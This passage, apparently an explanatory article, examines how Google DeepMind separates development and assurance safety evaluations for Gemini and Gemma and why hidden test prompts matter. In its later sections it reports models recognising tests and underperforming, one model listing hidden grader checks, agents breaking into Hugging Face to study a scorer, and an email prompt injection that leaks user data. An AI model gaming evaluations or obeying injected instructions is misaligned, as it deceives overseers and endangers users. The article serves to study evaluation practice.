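# Development and assurance evaluations at Google DeepMind

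## What are development and assurance evaluations, and how are they kept apart?

A safety evaluation tests how a language model handles requests that could lead to harm. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a reply. The tester gathers a set of requests, called prompts. Many are adversarial, meaning they are worded to draw out a harmful answer. The model answers each prompt, and a grader marks the answer as acceptable or as a violation of a written safety policy. The grader may be a person or a classifier, which is a program that imitates human judgements. The violation rate is the share of prompts that get a violating answer, so 30 violating answers to 1,000 prompts is a rate of 3%.

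The rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. A model that scores 3% on one set of prompts might score 30% on a harsher one, so two models can be compared fairly only on the same set. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that refuses every request scores zero.

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, runs two kinds of internal safety evaluation. The model's builders run development evaluations repeatedly during training to see where the model needs improvement. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations to inform the decision to release the model, using held-out prompts, which the laboratory keeps from the people and processes that train the model. Both kinds can cover the same policies, such as those on hate speech or dangerous advice, and both can produce a violation rate. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations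 of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whether they serve to improve the model or to improve decisions about it.

### From training run to release

Google's Gemini Team described the process in its first technical report, *Gemini*, in December 2023, and in more detail in a later version, *Gemini* (2023). For text, the team wanted adversarial prompts in 12 languages, for uses from code generation to text editing. Human testers collected and checked a few starting examples for each category of harm. A capable language model generated many more from these, and human reviewers filtered and rewrote the results. The team then split the collection into one part for development and one for assurance. For questions about images, experienced content moderators found the pictures and wrote the questions, and the team again divided the material in two.

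The held-out text prompts were therefore closely related to the development prompts, since both came from the same starting examples and generator. The Gemini Team also did not explain who handled the whole pool before the split. An assurance set like this can catch a model that has learned particular test items, but is less likely to catch a weakness that the whole pool misses.

Next, during training, the developers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, and run development evaluations on it. According to Weidinger and colleagues, developers use the results to track the model's performance over time, compare it with similar models and decide what to change. These evaluations are frequent enough that the teams working on Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, used classifiers in place of some human grading.

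The later version of *Gemini* gives an example of this loop. Early tests with adversarial images drew harmful captions from the models. The team had already fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples of safe answers to text prompts, but this did little for prompts that combined text with an image. So the team built a separate set of safe examples with images, trained on it, and later saw notable improvement on the tests. Developers working this way need to see the failing prompts and answers, because otherwise they would be guessing at the cause.

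A group outside the development team runs the assurance evaluations at the end of a training run or at another milestone. The evaluations are standardized for each modality (type of input and output, such as text or images). The content tests are run on the model without the safety filters that a finished product would add, so they measure the model's own behavior. Classifiers and human annotators grade the answers. For child safety, specialists from Google's Trust and Safety department write adversarial prompts and help judge the answers.

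The developers then receive only high-level findings. They might learn that the model is weak on harassment, but they do not get the prompts that exposed this. They have to find or write their own examples of the problem to fix it, so the held-out prompts can be used again.

The full results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), a panel of senior Google DeepMind staff from several disciplines that reviews the laboratory's work on ethical and safety grounds. Well before it receives these results, the RSC comments on safety policies, planned tests, and impact assessments, in which another internal team describes a model's likely benefits and harms. During the first Gemini project, it also set evaluation targets for key policy areas, including child safety. It played a similar role for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, giving feedback on early assessments of new capabilities and then reviewing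 the assurance results before release.

Google DeepMind usually says that assurance results "inform" release decisions, which is weaker than saying they "determine" them. The company does use some fixed thresholds. For Gemini 2.5, for example, it checked child-safety results against launch thresholds set by expert teams. But the Gemini Team published the RSC's 2023 targets without numbers and did not explain what would happen if a model missed one. Readers can tell that the council sees the evidence, but not how much evidence it would take to stop a release.

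Checks continue after the model is approved. Teams that build products on it receive the assurance findings and can add protections such as filters. Gemini Advanced, a paid chatbot service built on Gemini Ultra, went through its own tests with those protections switched on.

| | Development evaluation | Assurance evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the model | Inform governance review and the release decision |
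| Timing | Repeatedly, on checkpoints during training | Usually at the end of a milestone or training run |
| Who writes the prompts | Internal staff, or academics whose public benchmarks the developers adopt | Internal staff and specialists, in some cases from the same pool as the development prompts |
| Who runs the test | The model's developers | A group outside the development team |
| Who sees the prompts | The developers | The assurance group, but not the developers |
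| Who uses the result | The developers | The RSC and product teams; developers get high-level findings |

Google DeepMind staff call assurance evaluations "arm's-length" testing. Weidinger and colleagues explain the term only by the development team being unable to see the prompts, while the Gemini Team's definition adds that different people run the test. Either safeguard could be used without the other. Hidden prompts would guard against training on test items even without a second team, because an automated system could run them and return a score, but the developers would then interpret their own model's result. A second team could judge the answers independently even if everyone knew the prompts, but the model may have been trained on them.

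The separation is also limited, because the assurance group is outside the development team but inside the same company. Partners from outside Google run a further class of tests. Weidinger and colleagues also describe Google's safety and responsibility teams as applying their methods to both development and assurance work. The separation therefore keeps the people who train the model away from one set of prompts and from running one set of tests, but it probably does not divide Google's safety staff into two groups.

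### How the wording changed

The first version of *Gemini* gave the purpose of development evaluations as "hill-climbing", a term from optimisation that means changing something step by step so that a chosen score rises. The later version changed the purpose to "improving on responsibility criteria" and described the tests as "designed internally" instead of "designed by the Gemini team". It kept the definition of assurance evaluations almost word for word.

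Nothing suggests that the practice changed along with the phrase, but the older wording was more informative. It made clear that developers deliberately try to raise these scores, which is why a second set of tests that they have not tried to improve on is needed. The newer phrase gives a worthy aim but not the method. The later version does explain elsewhere that the assurance sets are held out to prevent overfitting, which is improvement on particular test items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind.

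Weidinger and colleagues published the most careful public account of this division in April 2024. They linked the design of assurance tests to two known weaknesses of model testing: contamination, where test items end up in the training data, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They also used the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the study of technology policy, to argue for testing at more than one stage. It holds that people understand a technology's effects best after its release, when they have the least power to change it. Tests during training come early enough to shape the model but estimate eventual harm less accurately than later tests, which leave less room to act. On this view, Google DeepMind would need both kinds of test even if developers never overfitted to a test.

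Google then used the terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Gemma Team's reports *Gemma 2* (August 2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) both have a section headed "Assurance Evaluations". They define "baseline assurance" as the model's violation rate on a large number of synthetic adversarial queries, as judged by human raters. The definition leaves out the separate team and the hidden prompts, the two features that set assurance apart in the Gemini documents. A reader who saw the term only in the Gemma reports would take it to mean safety testing in general.

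*Gemma 2* also shows that holding prompts out is not enough to make a test an assurance evaluation. The Gemma Team used a held-out set of safety prompts to compare its models with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but reported the results with ordinary quality measures, outside the assurance section. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold out test data, and Google DeepMind added an organisational rule about who keeps the data and who acts on the score.

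In 2025, Google DeepMind used both terms for Gemini 2.5. It also used the strong definition of assurance evaluations, in which a group outside the development team runs the tests on held-out prompt sets and gives the developers only high-level feedback. It presented the tests as a continuation of those for Gemini 1.5 and 2.0.

The terms are harder to follow in 2026. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) titles the corresponding section "Safety Evaluations" and drops the word "assurance". The Gemma Team writes that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as the Gemini models, so the new heading is weak evidence that the testing itself changed. In its responsibility update, Google (2026) describes its testing as "scaled evaluations and red teaming". In red teaming, people simulate attacks to find weaknesses, while "scaled evaluations" could include both development and assurance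 tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes much of its space to severe risks. Its headings cover chemical and biological misuse, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They also mention capability assessments, elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) and independent external testing. The headings don't show whether a separate group still runs hidden content-policy tests, or what Google calls them.

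Google DeepMind still held to the reasoning behind the hidden prompts in August 2026, when it announced a trial in which outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. It described it as critical that a model has not seen test prompts in advance (Google DeepMind, 2026).

### Baseline assurance and tests for dangerous capabilities

Google DeepMind has used "assurance" for two different sets of tests. Baseline assurance tests for ordinary misbehaviour, covering the content policies (including child safety), unfair bias, and any risks specific to one modality. In a typical bias test, the grader shows the model a photograph of a stranger and asks how educated the person is. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so a model that guesses may be relying on a stereotype.

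The other body of tests belongs to the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's policy for testing whether a model has capabilities that could cause severe harm. The company introduced the FSF in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. At the time of Gemini 2.5 it covered four areas:

- information that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
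- automated research on machine learning
- deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its developers' aims

The FSF defines critical capability levels for each area, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a significant risk of severe harm. Testers compare results with internal alert thresholds, which the company sets well below those levels to get an early warning.

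A violation rate describes how often a model misbehaves across many prompts. A capability test looks for the most a model can do, such as the hardest hacking exercise it can complete, and a single success may matter more than the average. The schedules differ too. For the first Gemini models, the team ran content-policy tests on every fine-tuned checkpoint that went into a Google product, and dangerous-capability tests on selected checkpoints with new or greater abilities. Oversight is also partly separate: Weidinger and colleagues describe an AGI Safety Council that concentrates on extreme risks, alongside the RSC with its broader remit. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

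The documents differ in how clearly they apply the same separation from developers to both baseline assurance and FSF tests. In December 2023, before the FSF existed, the Gemini Team listed dangerous-capability tests as part of assurance, so the requirements for an outside group and strictly held-out data applied to them too. For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind presented baseline assurance and FSF tests together and described the separation once, for assurance evaluations in general. Its account of the FSF tests covered thresholds and schedules but did not repeat the rule. The separation clearly covers baseline assurance, but it is only plausible that it also covers the FSF tests.

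At least some capability tests could not be kept strictly secret. The Gemma Team tested *Gemma 2* on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises from outside researchers, and gave readers a GitHub address for Google DeepMind's own suite of exercises. Secrecy may matter less here than in content-safety tests. A model that has seen the answers to a content-safety test looks safer than it should, while one that has seen the solutions to a hacking exercise looks more dangerous than it should, so the likely error is a false alarm. The worry with capability tests is that they will understate the danger because a developer eager to release a model will not try very hard to bring out its abilities. Hiding the prompts does not address that problem, but having a separate team run the tests might.

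The split between the two sets of tests also explains a shortcut in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. The Gemma Team ran fewer tests because it reasoned that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. This argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, since if a large model cannot plan a cyberattack, a weaker related model probably cannot either. It does not apply to violation rates, because a smaller model can easily have a higher rate than a larger one. The team did run the baseline tests on Gemma 3 itself.

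When a company downloads Gemma's open weights and fine-tunes them, it makes a new model that Google's own assurance tests can't cover. Google therefore recommends held-out assurance tests to outside developers as well, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* directs them to Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit for guidance. A small firm can easily follow part of this advice by restricting access to some of its test prompts before training begins. Having a separate group do the testing is harder when the same few people build the model, test it and decide when to release it.

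## Why hide test prompts from the people who build the model?

Weidinger and colleagues want hidden prompts to guard against two weaknesses, contamination and Goodhart's law, which together cover three ways a violation rate can come out too low. Test items can get into the training data. Developers can train against the particular failures a test has shown them. And a team that tests many checkpoints can keep the one with the lowest rate. That rate is misleading even if nobody has trained on anything connected with the test.

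### Test items in the training data

Contamination can happen without cheating. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and people soon copy a new benchmark (a published set of test items) into code repositories, forums and other datasets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that developers then struggle to keep every copy out of the next training run. Weidinger and colleagues therefore write that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life".

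*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The researchers tested four public base models, which have gone through only the first, general stage of training. They showed the models a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a typo in one of the originals.

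When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE might have solved some of the reproduced items anyway, so the 16.6-point drop probably overstates how much the detected leaks raised its score. However, the method would miss any leaked item that the model did not reproduce.

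### Training aimed at known failures

A developer can also distort a score without training on any test items. Suppose a development set contains 40 prompts that ask for dangerous advice inside a fictional story, and the model fails most of them. The developers write 500 similar stories, pair them with refusals and train the model on them. The violation rate drops. The model may have learned to withhold dangerous advice, or it may have learned to be wary of stories, and the same 40 prompts can't show which it learned. Training this way is legitimate, but the developers need different prompts to measure how well the fix worked.

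*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of optimisation "benchmaxxing" and reports a test for it on 89 programming tasks. After small changes to the requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the fall could be because the altered tasks are harder.

A training experiment gives firmer evidence, because the researchers controlled the data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of arena data. As the share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

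### Picking the checkpoint that scores best

Now take a team with 20 checkpoints that are all equally safe. Each truly violates the policy on 5% of prompts of the relevant kind, and the team tests each one on its own random draw of 200 prompts. The average count is 10 violations, but luck spreads the counts, with a standard deviation of about 3. Let F(k) be the binomial probability that one checkpoint gets k violations or fewer. The chance that all 20 get more than k is then (1 − F(k))²⁰, and adding up these chances gives the expected lowest count:

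(1 − F(0))²⁰ + (1 − F(1))²⁰ + (1 − F(2))²⁰ + … ≈ 4.7

That is a violation rate of 2.4%, less than half the true rate. If the team picks this checkpoint and tests it on fresh prompts, it will average 5%, because it scored better than the others only by luck. A single checkpoint has about a 12% chance of scoring 3% or lower, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 93%.

The calculation assumes that the checkpoints are equally safe, that results are independent across prompts and checkpoints, and that the team chooses on this score alone. Real checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and usually face the same prompts, so chance affects their results in similar ways and the lowest rate is less extreme. If some checkpoints are safer, choosing the lowest rate will tend to select them, and only part of the apparent advantage will disappear on retesting. Larger tests also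 make the lowest rate less extreme. With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, its expected value is about 4.1%.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. To see how much chance alone could change a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one checkpoint. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them, even though the margin of error on each score was about 20 points. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

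Hidden prompts give an unbiased result only if the developers have already chosen the checkpoint. If an assurance group tested all 20 checkpoints on the hidden prompts and the company released the one with the lowest rate, the full selection bias would return.

### How far scores fall on fresh items

The obvious way to measure overfitting is to write new test items and see how far the score falls, though it may also fall because the new items are harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost ten years, often tuning them on the same images they used for testing. Recht and his colleagues built a new test set by the original procedure, using photographs from the same website and period and giving labellers the same instructions.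 Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

The fall could have come from models adapting to the old images, from the new images being harder, or from chance. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for only about one point. If adaptation had caused the fall, the later models should have lost the most, since they followed the longest period of tuning on the same images. Instead, they lost slightly less than the early ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder and that adaptation was an unlikely explanation.

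This is good evidence that reusing a test set doesn't necessarily ruin it. It applies only partly to language models, which learn from web text that may include the test itself, and results for those models are mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a study in which Scale AI wrote new school mathematics questions to match a well-known public set. Some leading models did about as well on both sets, while some versions of the Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new questions.

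Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models ranked on original test items and on reworded ones. The rank correlation was 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. But models that developers had deliberately trained on the test items scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording. The ranking can survive contamination if all the models gain about equally, and these 47 come from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, well before ERNIE-5.5. A stable ranking is also little help for a release decision, which depends on how often the model being considered misbehaves. An inflated score hides that even if every competitor's score is inflated too.

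Measurements on safety tests are scarcer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from published collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

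Young suspects contamination. But many of the new prompts are also subtler, presenting a harmful request as research or company business, so they may simply be harder. The ImageNet comparison had the same problem to a lesser degree. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts as blunt as the old ones. On the present evidence, a good result on public safety prompts can be a very poor guide to results on other prompts, and it isn't clear how much of that is due to overfitting.

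### What the findings give away

Google DeepMind's developers receive only high-level findings from assurance evaluations, but even a very short result reveals some information about the hidden prompts. Suppose they learn only whether the model passed, and a pass means at most 3% violations on 200 prompts. A model with a true violation rate of 5% passes by luck about 12% of the time. If the team keeps resubmitting the model with changes that do nothing for safety, and each result is independent, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 48%.

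Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how often people can safely reuse a held-out set when each new question depends on earlier answers. One of their arguments counts the possible sequences of answers. After k yes-or-no replies, developers could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sequences, so there are at most 2ᵏ models they might submit next. If any model fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a badly misleading score, then after ten replies the chance for the model they actually submit is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. After 20 replies the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and real developers will usually do much better, but it explains why a laboratory would limit even brief feedback.

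The same paper describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that rations information about the hidden set. The analyst has full access to the training set and asks how well a result holds up on the hidden set. Thresholdout compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a set amount, such as 0.01 with a little random noise, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden figure with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate over a very large number of questions, provided few of them expose overfitting.

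An assurance group could copy this quite closely. It would tell developers if the hidden results match their own, give them a deliberately imprecise figure otherwise, and retire the prompts after a fixed number of mismatches. Reporting high-level findings provides some of that imprecision. Weidinger and colleagues do not mention a limit on mismatches.

The proof also relies on the hidden items being a random sample of the cases that matter, and it is hard to sample attacks that people have yet to invent. Feedback that changes the model is also not always a harmful leak. If developers hear that the model is weak on harassment and then reduce harassment across the board, the lower rate on the hidden prompts reflects a real improvement.

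The straightforward fix for a worn-out set of prompts is to replace it. Weidinger and colleagues say that adversarial prompts for both kinds of evaluation need regular review and should incorporate new weaknesses found through red teaming and live monitoring. New prompts are not tied to earlier findings and can include newer attacks. But people have to write and check them, often working with unpleasant material, and the new rate is no longer comparable with the old one. A rise from 3% to 5% could mean a worse model or harsher prompts, and the ImageNet study showed how difficult it is to match an old test even by following the same procedure. Running the previous model on the new prompts would settle the question, but it would require another round of testing.

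Rewording the old prompts takes less work, but it may not be enough. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built programming tasks with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that no model could work out from the question. Singh trained two versions of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the fact and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost the same when the questions were reworded, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the data structure or programming interface was changed. Safety prompts have no such secret fact, so these figures don't transfer directly to them, but the experiment shows that a model can apply what it learned from a test item to a disguised version of it.

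### Where hidden prompts do not help

Secret test prompts can have the same gaps as the development set. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, has a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading. Each has 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one pool, and MLCommons can rotate in reserve prompts to check for overfitting. This design is well suited to catching a model that has learned the practice prompts. But the prompts are written to imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of AI safety, not expert attackers who adjust each message to the model's last reply. A model could score equally well on both sets and still produce unsafe responses to an expert attacker within minutes.

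The first Gemini text prompts also came from a single pool and had the same weakness. Weidinger and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which human testers change their approach during a conversation in response to Gemini's replies.

The grading may also be wrong, and new prompts don't correct a judge's errors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two automated judges. They agreed almost perfectly on whether models had refused harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.990, but their verdicts on harmful compliance, which violation rates depend on, were much less stable. If developers and the assurance group use similar classifiers, a model that has learned to satisfy the classifier during training will probably satisfy it on the hidden prompts too.

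A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Even a prompt it has never seen can look like a test if it is oddly blunt or lacks the clutter of a real conversation. If a model would give violating answers to 5% of such requests in ordinary use, but recognises half of the test prompts as tests and answers those safely, it will score about 2.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kind will make that figure more precise without correcting it. Google DeepMind evidently takes the possibility seriously, as the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

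Keeping a test secret from staff does not guarantee that it stays secret from the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach and to list its instructions, listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked, although the task never mentioned them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

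## What do the published results show, and what do they leave out?

Google DeepMind publishes results from development evaluations, the tests that developers work to improve on, mostly as numbers. It reports results from assurance evaluations, which check the developers' work, almost entirely in words, with phrases such as "low violation rates". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, includes both kinds of results, so it is useful for checking how far they agree.

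### Gemini 2.5 in words and in numbers

The assurance results are mostly good. The team writes that the models met or beat the launch thresholds for child safety. On the content policies, the models had lower violation rates than Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 for most types of input, and those families had already improved significantly on Gemini 1.0. The team doesn't give violation rates for any of these generations, so readers can't tell how large the improvements were.

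Questions about images drew violating answers more often than other inputs did, though the team calls the overall rates low. Violation rates also tended to be slightly higher when graders could see the model's thinking traces, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the bias tests, the models made fewer unsupported guesses about people in pictures than Gemini 1.5 did, but they made such guesses more often about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. The team doesn't report the size of that gap.

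The automated results come under the heading "Results on Training/Development Evaluations", so they clearly belong to the other kind of test. The team reports each one as a change from the matching Gemini 1.5 model, and a minus sign here means fewer violations:

| Policy violations | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Text in other languages | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
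| Questions about images | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) describes figures like these as absolute changes, so they are probably percentage points. They are hard to interpret without a starting rate. A fall of 0.9 points could take a model's violation rate from 2% to 1.1%, which would nearly halve it, or from 30% to 29.1%, which would barely change it.

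The development and assurance evaluations both show that images are a weak spot, although the development figures compare model generations and the assurance finding compares types of input.

The development and assurance results agree less well on whether Gemini 2.5 improved on Gemini 2.0. Both Flash models have the same baseline, so their development scores can be compared directly. 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash by 4.5 points on English text, 8.9 points on other languages and 1.2 points on images. Yet the assurance tests found lower violation rates for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0 on most inputs. The team lists four input types (text, images, video and audio), so "most" should include text or images. The results can be reconciled with some effort, since the assurance statement covers the whole family and the development figures include no Gemini 2.0 Pro.

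A change in how readily the models refuse may explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained 2.5 to answer more of them. On helpfulness, 2.0 Flash scored 13.2% below the Gemini 1.5 baseline and 2.5 Flash scored 13.6% above it. When a model answers more borderline requests, an automated grader has more to flag. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that most were false alarms or not egregious. The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for creative work such as historical fiction. Different graders or prompts in the assurance evaluations could easily have produced a better result.

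Overfitting would normally cause development scores to improve while hidden test scores lagged behind. The Gemini 2.5 results show the opposite pattern, but they are only weak evidence against serious overfitting because one side of the comparison is described in words, without numbers.

The development results also changed considerably between documents. In the May card, Google reported that the latest 2.5 Pro had 8.6% fewer violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro on English text and 2.8% fewer on images. In the later technical report, the improvement on text was only 0.9%, and image violations had increased by 1.8%. The team notes that it had updated the text tests to cover more safety issues, which may explain the first change. It mentions no such update to the image test, so the second change may be due to a newer version of the model. The model card also shows that the development and assurance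 tests ran on different schedules. For the May version, Google reported all five development measures again but repeated the assurance tests only for child safety.

### Gemini 3 and after

In the May 2025 card, Google listed human red teaming and assurance evaluations separately, and described only the assurance evaluators as outside the development team. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), from November, no longer included an entry on assurance evaluations or mentioned the RSC. Its entry on red teaming now described specialists "who sit outside of the model development team".

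The red-teaming results cover much of the same ground as the old assurance results. The outside specialists give developers high-level findings, the model met its child-safety thresholds, and its content safety was similar to or better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card no longer states that the testers keep a set of prompts hidden. Red teamers who improvise will still produce new prompts, which protects against memorised test items. But their attacks vary from one model to the next, so the claim that a model "improved" rests on a less exact comparison than a fixed set of prompts would allow. The card is consistent with Google DeepMind having merged the assurance tests into red teaming, renamed them or stopped describing them.

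In development evaluations, violations on English text fell by 10.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but violations on images rose by 3.1%. Google DeepMind classed the image violations as non-egregious. Image violations had also risen from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro, but the two increases can't be added together because the tests changed in between.

The same contrast appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card (September 2026). In the automated tests, violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 percentage points over Gemini 3.7 Flash. The company calls this a slight regression, but again gives no starting rate. The human red teamers found "similar or improved" content safety. The results may differ because the red teamers worked mainly in English, or because the automated grader makes more mistakes in other languages. The card doesn't give the languages the red teamers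 used or the number of attacks they tried.

Much of this wording is reused from one model to the next. The sentence saying that flagged answers were mostly false positives or not egregious appears in the Gemini 2.5 report, the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card. The three cards also use the same statement, apart from the model's name, to report that the model met its child-safety thresholds. These statements may well be true each time, but readers learn little about a particular model from a sentence that also described its predecessors.

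Google DeepMind discloses much more about severe risks than about ordinary content violations. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard challenges in a test of hacking skills, and that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has at least 80 pages on frontier safety alone. Google DeepMind is evidently willing to publish detailed safety results, so it has chosen to say little about ordinary content violations.

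### What a reader would need to check the practice

Six pieces of information would let an outsider judge whether the assurance tests work as Google DeepMind describes. Google says it withholds detail mainly to protect the prompts and because its changing datasets make it difficult to compare model generations.

| Information | What Google has published | Do its reasons justify withholding it? |
|---|---|---|
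| Number of assurance prompts | Nothing for Gemini 2.5 or the later cards | No |
| Violation rates | Descriptions such as "low" or "improved" | Only for comparisons between different datasets |
| Launch thresholds | That they exist for child safety and that models met them | No |
| Graders | A general mix of people and classifiers for the first Gemini models, and little since | Partly, because developers could train a model to satisfy a known grader |
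| Gap between development and assurance scores | Nothing | No, if both scores are for the same model |
| Releases that a result delayed or changed | No case involving content policies | No |

The number of prompts matters most when a result looks very good. A model that violates the policy on 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of producing no violations on 300 independent prompts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no violations on 3,000 prompts would be equally strong evidence against a rate of 0.1%, but "low violation rates" could describe either test.

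The risk of overfitting, which Google cites in the May 2025 card, is a good reason to hide the prompts, but not to hide how many there are or how often the model failed. The Gemini Team has published both figures for another hidden test. In that test, an attacker sends the user an email containing concealed instructions. When asked to summarise the email, the model may obey them and send the user's private information to the attacker. *Gemini 2.5* gives the success rate of each attack on 500 held-out scenarios, including 53.6% for one attack on 2.5 Flash. The team also published absolute violation rates from automated red teaming, in which other Gemini models search for prompts that make the tested model fail. For dangerous content, the rate was 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% for 2.5 Pro.

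Frequent, detailed results could reveal too much about the prompts, but one overall rate per major release would tell developers very little beyond the high-level findings they already receive.

Changing datasets are a good reason not to compare rates over time, but Google could still publish a single model's rate on the current prompts with a warning against comparing it with older figures. It could also run the older model on the new prompts, as it does for its development tests. The Gemini Team reported, from its assurance comparisons, that violation rates had fallen, and evidence good enough to support that claim should also support an approximate number.

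Neither reason applies to the thresholds. Google may be reluctant to publish a child-safety threshold because any figure above zero would look terrible, even if it were a sensible statistical limit for an adversarial test. This is my guess, and Google has not given this reason.

Little information is available about graders, even when outsiders take part. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, records that Google mentions "external raters" in its red teaming of the Gemini app but doesn't name them.

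The most serious omission is the gap between development and assurance scores, because the assurance prompts are hidden to guard against overfitting. A gap that widened over several releases would be a warning, though a single gap wouldn't prove overfitting, since the hidden prompts may be harder. Google DeepMind has both scores and could publish the difference without revealing any prompts.

Google has not described a case in which an assurance result on content policies delayed a release. The nearest example concerns dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. It still released the model, which had not reached the critical level. A public record containing only passes could mean that developers fix problems before the final test, or that the thresholds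 are easy to meet. The documents also differ on the role of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). According to the May model card, the council "made release decisions", but according to the technical report it "informs" them.

Google DeepMind's August 2026 trial with outside testers could make it possible to check results without exposing the prompts. The tests run in cryptographically secure environments, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the set-up protects both the model's weights and the benchmark. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from an earlier generation, so it is better evidence about the method than about Google's current releases. If the method works at scale, the need to protect prompts will be a weaker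 reason for asking readers to take results on trust.

### The missing model card of April 2025

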